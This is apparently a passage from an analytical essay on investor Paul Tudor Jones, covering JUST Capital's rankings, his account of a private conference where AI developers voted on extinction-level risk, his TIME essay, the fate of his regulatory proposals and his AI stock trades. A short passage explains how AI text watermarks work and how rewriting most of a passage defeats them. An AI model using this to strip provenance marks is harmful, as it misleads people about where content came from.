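Jones explained the thinking behind JUST Capital in a 2015 TED talk on rethinking capitalism. He does not object to markets or profit, but he argued that companies had come to focus too narrowly on profit and that this was widening the gap between the rich and everyone else. He warned that such gaps end in revolution, higher taxes or war, and he wanted companies to close this one themselves before that happened.

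Just Capital's *Final 2026 Ranking Methodology* (2026) sorts the public's priorities under workers, customers, communities, the environment, and shareholders and governance. Fair pay consistently ranks first. Jones said on CNBC in February 2025 that about 40 percent of the measures concern the treatment of workers, and that half of the 1,000 largest companies don't pay a living wage, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's transcript *Paul Tudor Jones*. He thought Donald Trump had won the 2024 election because working people felt they weren't getting a fair deal. He called Just Capital's polling "as MAGA as there is anything", presumably to keep conservatives from dismissing it.

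The latest ranking, which Just Capital (2026) published with CNBC in March, covers 933 companies and 17 issues. Its 21 industry leaders include HP in technology, Nike in consumer products and Starbucks in travel and leisure.

Jones told Goldman Sachs that companies that follow the public's priorities "end up being more profitable", but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Just Capital reports that an index of its top 100 companies has beaten an equal-weighted index of the 1,000 largest by 55.6 percent since 2019. Equal weighting counts a fairly small company as much as Apple, and the largest companies did best in those years. In the CNBC interview, Jones said that the top 100 had beaten the S&P 500, which the largest companies dominate, by "just a little bit". Just Capital's broader index has beaten the size-weighted version of the benchmark by 12.7 percent since 2016, at most a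 little over 1 percent a year. Even a real advantage wouldn't show that good behavior causes profits, since profitable companies can more easily afford to pay well. The figures do offer some reassurance to investors who worry that decent companies make bad investments.

Just Capital now also polls on AI. For its *Americans worry capitalism won’t work for them in the AI era* (2026), the Harris Poll asked 1,008 adults in October 2026 how AI was affecting them. Positive answers exceeded negative ones by 42 percentage points, but by only 14 points for a question about the next few years. The environment was the only area where negative answers outnumbered positive ones. In other polling, 65 percent said all Americans should get a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies create, and 64 percent thought companies should put more than 5 percent of their AI investment into safety. Support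 for sharing the wealth might drop if people were told who would pay.

Both organizations also give Jones regular reasons to appear on television. He went on CNBC in February 2025 to present JUST Capital's ranking for that year, and within minutes the host was asking him about tariffs and falling stocks. On May 6, six days before Robin Hood's spring benefit, he used another CNBC interview to talk about AI. *Hedge fund billionaire says 2025 is ‘so much more potentially explosive’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that he gave the channel an interview that October ahead of the foundation's investor conference.

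## How Jones came to warn about AI

Jones's warnings about AI began with a private technology conference in the spring of 2025. According to AdvisorAnalyst, he told a podcast the following year that 35 to 40 people attended, including one "modeler" from each of the four largest AI companies. By "modeler," Jones means a senior developer of a leading AI model. U.Today's *Billionaire Bitcoin Investor Paul Tudor Jones Says AI Could Wipe out Half* (2025) reports that the conference followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. That is presumably why Jones doesn't name the four modelers, and it also means that almost everything known about the meeting comes from him.

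On CNBC's *Squawk Box* on May 6, 2025, Jones first described a panel of four AI modelers that had disturbed him, though he thought AI could do a lot of good in health and education. The filmmaker Paul Jay reproduces the passage in *Big Tech Sees the Fire but Won’t Name the Arsonist*. Someone in the audience asked what the four were doing about AI security, and the answer was that competition between companies and countries left nobody able to stop and think about what they were building. One modeler was buying 100 acres in the Midwest and stocking it with cattle, chickens and provisions. He expected the world to take the threat seriously only after an accident had killed 50 to 100 million people.

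### The vote

The claim that made headlines came from a breakout session after the panel, where participants had to agree or disagree with the proposition that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing half of humanity within 20 years. Axios' *Paul Tudor Jones issues warnings about AI, tariffs* quotes Jones as saying that all four modelers argued in favor. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Paul Tudor Jones To CNBC*, which excerpts the same interview, quotes him as saying that the "vast majority of the room" moved to the disagree side.

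Both accounts can be true, since four people were only about a tenth of the room. But a reader who hears only one gets a very different idea of what happened. Jones gave only the modelers' side when he wrote about the vote in TIME that June.

In these accounts, whoever wrote the proposition chose the 10 percent figure, and the others only agreed or disagreed with it. Someone who put the chance at 2 percent would have disagreed, and so, strictly, would someone who put it at 40. The modelers probably meant "at least 10 percent", but the vote doesn't show whether they would also have agreed to 5 or to 30. Still, these four knew the technology better than most of the people who disagreed with them, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its dangers in private.

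Their view isn't unusual among AI researchers. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023, 38 to 51 percent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent. The survey predates the conference and asked about a worse outcome over a longer or unlimited period, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable.

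If the proposition is right, the expected number of deaths in a world of 8.2 billion people is

0.10 × 0.50 × 8.2 billion = 410 million.

Over 20 years that comes to about 20 million a year, roughly a third as many people as now die each year of all causes. If the risk is the same every year, the annual probability *r* satisfies

(1 − *r*)²⁰ = 0.90,

which makes *r* about 0.5 percent.

The annual risk is unlikely to stay constant if the danger comes from models that keep getting more capable. If it instead rises by the same amount each year, it starts at about 0.05 percent and reaches 1 percent in the twentieth year, with half of the total risk falling in the last six years. Governments would have more time to prepare, but after many quiet years they might decide that preparation was unnecessary.

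The case for precautions doesn't depend much on the exact figure. Even if the modelers were too pessimistic by a factor of ten, there would still be 41 million expected deaths. But an expected value is no more reliable than the probability used to calculate it, and this probability came from opinions expressed in a meeting room.

Jones said on CNBC that AI models were gaining between 25 and 500 percent in "efficiency and performance" every three or four quarters, which he called a "vertical lift". He didn't say what was being measured, and the range is wide enough to fit almost any outcome. Over five years, performance would triple at 25 percent a year but grow about 150,000-fold at 500 percent every three quarters. The figures are too imprecise to rebut the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, who doubted the alarm about exponential progress.

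### The risk manager's case

Jones told CNBC that he is "not a tech expert", but argued that he should be heard because he had spent his life managing risk and because the people building AI were themselves describing something very dangerous that they felt helpless to stop. He thought artificial superintelligence would probably arrive within four years, while Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were both in office, and said Trump "has to get in the game". He compared the rules he wanted to speed limits, which exist even though cars can go twice as fast.

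He also compared AI with the atomic bomb. He said large language models had been around for 30 months, while the United States had needed only 18 to set up the Atomic Energy Commission. The dates are about right. Congress passed the law within a year of Hiroshima, and the commission took over the nuclear program in January 1947, about 17 months after the bombing. But the commission owned the country's bomb material and ran the factories that made it, far more control than Jones has proposed for AI. Congress also acted after the bomb had killed more than 100,000 people, so the example fits the modeler's prediction about accidents at least as well as Jones's hope that governments will act first.

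Jones was vague about how AI would kill so many people. Axios noted that he mentioned "biohacking" and "weapons" without giving details and didn't immediately respond to a request for more. As a counterpoint, it cited biosecurity experts who think AI could help spot an outbreak while it is still small. That is a real benefit, but it reduces the danger only if detection improves faster than the ability to make new pathogens, and nobody in the exchange offered evidence on whether it would.

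Jay criticized Jones from the left. He thought Jones had recognized the danger but refused to name its cause, which Jay believes is a profit-driven race among companies and governments. Jay wants AI under public ownership, and he faulted Jones for leaving out the use of AI in the command of nuclear weapons. The charge that Jones refused to name the cause is only partly fair, because Jones had reported the modelers' complaint about competition, and his TIME essay blames "unfettered profit seeking" for the opioid epidemic. Public ownership would not necessarily end the race, since governments owned the nuclear weapons programs of the Cold War and still raced. Jay's point about nuclear command is stronger, because none of Jones's proposals deals with it directly.

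Five weeks after the CNBC interview, Jones was talking mainly about jobs. On June 11 he told Bloomberg that gains from technology had gone overwhelmingly to the rich for decades and that AI could widen the gap, Bloomberg Law reported. He also worried that a "Libertarian bent" in the Trump administration would hinder regulation.

Jones (2025) put both fears into an essay published in TIME on June 25. It opens with unemployment among recent college graduates, which stood at 5.8 percent, above the national rate. Jones connected this to a forecast by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He reasoned that high unemployment would strain the safety nets of states and cities until many went bankrupt. In his view, the federal government, with debt above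 120 percent of annual output, could not easily rescue them, so bonds would fall and take stocks down too.

He called this the worst case, and parts of it are shaky. One unemployment rate can't show that AI caused the graduates' trouble, and American states have no legal way to declare bankruptcy, although they can default. The essay also puts the share of productivity gains that went to shareholders over the past 45 years at more than 92 percent. Output per hour has roughly doubled in that time. If workers began with 60 percent of output and received 8 percent of the gain, their share would now be

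(60 + 8) / 200 = 34 percent.

It is actually about half. Workers have lost ground, but by much less than Jones's figure implies.

The best argument in the essay is about options. Jones wrote that every major financial disaster of his career happened because someone "sold optionality on something they did not fully understand". The seller of an option collects a small payment now and promises to cover a loss that probably won't occur. A seller who collects $1 a month and has a 2 percent chance each month of owing $100 loses an average of $1 a month. But he has a 62 percent chance of going two years without owing anything, and during that time his business will look very successful.

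Jones's three examples don't all fit this equally well. Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, sold options on a large scale, and before 2008 the insurer AIG sold protection against mortgage losses. In 1987 the problem was closer to the reverse, because pension funds believed that portfolio insurance gave them something like an option when nobody had sold them one.

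Jones used the argument against a proposed ten-year moratorium on US states enforcing their own AI laws, which was then part of the federal budget bill. The right to regulate later is a kind of option, and it is worth most when nobody can predict what will happen. Jones pointed out that nobody can explain many of the answers today's models give. Someone who expects AI to be harmless can accept this reasoning, because a state that keeps the right to regulate doesn't have to use it. The drawback is that companies have to plan for fifty sets of rules that might change.

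Jones said the other main reason for deregulation was fear of China. He thought that if someone tried to use AI against humanity, there was a 5 percent chance it would be China and a 95 percent chance it would be "others", including terrorists, because no national leader would want that as a legacy. His argument addresses only the most extreme fear. Many people who worry about China expect it to use a lead in AI to dominate other countries, which it could do without trying to wipe out humanity.

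### What happened to the four proposals

The essay ends with four requests. Jones got the first within a week, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to take the moratorium out of the budget bill. Governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups had been campaigning against the moratorium for weeks, so an essay published six days before the vote can't have made much difference. That December, Trump revived the idea with an executive order that Aesop Academy (2026) describes as centralizing AI policy and constraining state laws. The order set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, though, so it is weaker than the moratorium would have been.

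Second, he asked for a federal law requiring watermarks on everything AI produces, with criminal penalties for AI fraud and "intent to harm". Congress has not passed a general watermarking law. California passed one in 2024 that covers images, video and sound from the largest AI services. The European Union's AI Act, passed the same year, also requires providers to mark AI-made content. Fraud committed with AI was already a crime.

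Jones has repeatedly brought up watermarks. On the 2026 podcast, he said that credible people had contacted him twice in a year about material that turned out to be fake. Podcast Digest's *Legendary Trader Paul Tudor Jones on AI Risk, Bubbles and Buffett* reports that he called for jail after three knowing violations.

Watermarks can be removed. One way to watermark text is to use a secret key to divide the possible next words into two equal groups and make the model favor one of them. An ordinary 200-word passage contains about 100 words from the favored group. A marked passage that draws three-quarters of its words from that group contains about 150, which is seven standard deviations more than chance would produce. If someone rewrites four-fifths of the marked passage, the count falls to about 110, which could easily be chance. Aesop Academy notes that researchers have repeatedly broken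 watermarks in model output. Signed records of where a file came from work better, but mainly for honest producers who want to prove their material is real.

A watermark might still catch careless deception, which is probably most of it, but it would not stop someone from making a virus. The measure Jones asks for first would therefore do little about the danger that alarmed him most.

The third proposal was a bipartisan commission on how to share productivity gains, but the federal government doesn't appear to have created one. Trump has shown little interest in broader rules. In September 2026, he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Amodei was still asking for federal regulation on November 30 (Nitzberg, 2026, *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*).

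Jones's last request was for talks with China on shared safety protocols. AllMind AI's *Paul Tudor Jones says U.S. is late to regulating AI*, a summary of a CNBC article from May 2026, mentions a growing dialogue between the U.S. and Chinese governments on AI safety, but no immediate policy. Trump flew to Beijing the following week for a two-day summit with Xi.

### The story in 2026

The podcast *Invest Like the Best* released a long interview with Jones on April 28, 2026, which its host had recorded in mid-February, according to the show's notes to *Paul Tudor Jones*. Jones retold the conference story with one important change. In May 2025 he had said that a single modeler predicted nothing would happen until 50 or 100 million people died. In the interview he called this "pretty much the consensus answer". Podcast Digest dates the conference to 18 months earlier, which would put it in 2024,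 but Jones's first account fits the spring of 2025 much better. He said on CNBC that he had heard Elon Musk's estimate of a 20 percent chance of annihilation two months before, and Musk gave it in February 2025.

The version Jones gave soon after the conference deserves more weight, because people often make a striking story neater when they retell it. Under the Chatham House Rule, the modelers can't correct him in public without revealing that they were there. The change may still be innocent, since the other three may have nodded, or Jones may have talked to them afterward.

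On the podcast, Jones also argued that people have always innovated by building something, breaking it and trying again, but never with a technology whose failures could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. Trial and error works only if someone survives the error to learn from it. His trading rules, which put defense first, follow the same logic.

Jones used to take a "really negative" view of a world without jobs, because people get so much of their sense of significance from work, but he had come to think they might adapt. He still expected this to be perhaps the biggest challenge within four or five years. Podcast Digest also reports that the investor Warren Buffett sent him a note after a CNBC appearance, agreeing with him completely but adding that "the genie's out of the bottle".

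Jones returned to CNBC on May 7, "fresh off an intimate AI conference", in the words of Squawk Pod's *Paul Tudor Jones with an AI Outlook 5/7/26* (2026). He called AI the greatest challenge humanity had ever faced and said of regulation, "We're late already." He said 80 percent of the conference's participants had supported regulating AI, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. The rise could reflect changed minds or a different guest list, and people who agree that AI needs regulation may want entirely different rules. Aesop Academy similarly criticizes the slogan "regulate AI" and thinks the useful question is which specific rule an investor wants.

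### Buying the shares

In the same interview, Jones said he had been buying more AI stocks. He compared ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to the early personal computers, which set off a long rise in productivity, and thought the AI bull market had "another year or two to run" (Jain, 2026, *Paul Tudor Jones Draws Apple II Parallel For ChatGPT, Claude Code*). IBTimes UK's *Paul Tudor Jones Warns of a 'Breathtaking' Market Crash* reports that he expected a gain of around 40 percent, followed by a severe correction.

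Jones had been saying since the previous October that the market felt like 1999. The Nasdaq index lost about 78 percent of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. An investor who makes 40 percent and then holds through a fall that size ends up with about 31 cents for every dollar he started with, so the purchase makes sense only for someone who plans to sell before the fall.

By October 13 Jones was planning to bet against American stocks. "I'll be short the whole year," he told CNBC about 2027, according to 龙's article *传奇投资者Paul Tudor Jones：当前美股类似2000年科网泡沫破灭前夕，我明年将全年做空* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Five months earlier he had expected the AI rally to last until at least the spring of 2027.

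His reasons concerned markets and government deficits, and had almost nothing to do with AI being dangerous. For years companies had supported share prices by buying back their own stock. Now Anthropic and OpenAI were about to sell shares to the public, the rocket company SpaceX had just completed a large offering, and many others would issue stock to pay for AI construction. He thought the balance of supply and demand was the worst since 2002. He also expected oil to rise by another $20 to $25 a barrel, and put the odds at 60 to 40 that markets were about to force Washington to deal with its deficits. According to *做空美股，知名大佬突然发声* (2026), a report by the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (证券时报), he saw a market divided between companies that had profited from AI and those that hadn't. He said politicians never raise taxes or cut spending until a crisis makes them, which is very close to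 what the modeler had said about AI safety.

These trades are weak evidence of whether Jones believes his warnings, even if they look hypocritical beside them. A risk of 0.5 percent a year hardly affects a trade that lasts two years. If he expects a 40 percent gain and allows for a 1 percent chance that catastrophe wipes out the investment, his expected gain falls to a little under 39 percent. Selling the shares wouldn't protect him either, since cash would be of little use if half of humanity died. Jones said as much in May 2025, when he told CNBC that markets were "irrelevant" to the subject.

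The purchases make it harder to present Jones as arguing against his own interests. Regulation can help large companies by raising costs for smaller rivals, as AllMind AI observes, and an owner of the biggest AI stocks might profit from it. Anthropic's shares soared on the day in November when Amodei published his call for federal rules, though one day's trading can't show that investors were reacting to the essay. Jones's short position gives him the opposite incentive, because alarm about AI could push prices down. But he had been warning about AI for 17 months before he announced the bet.
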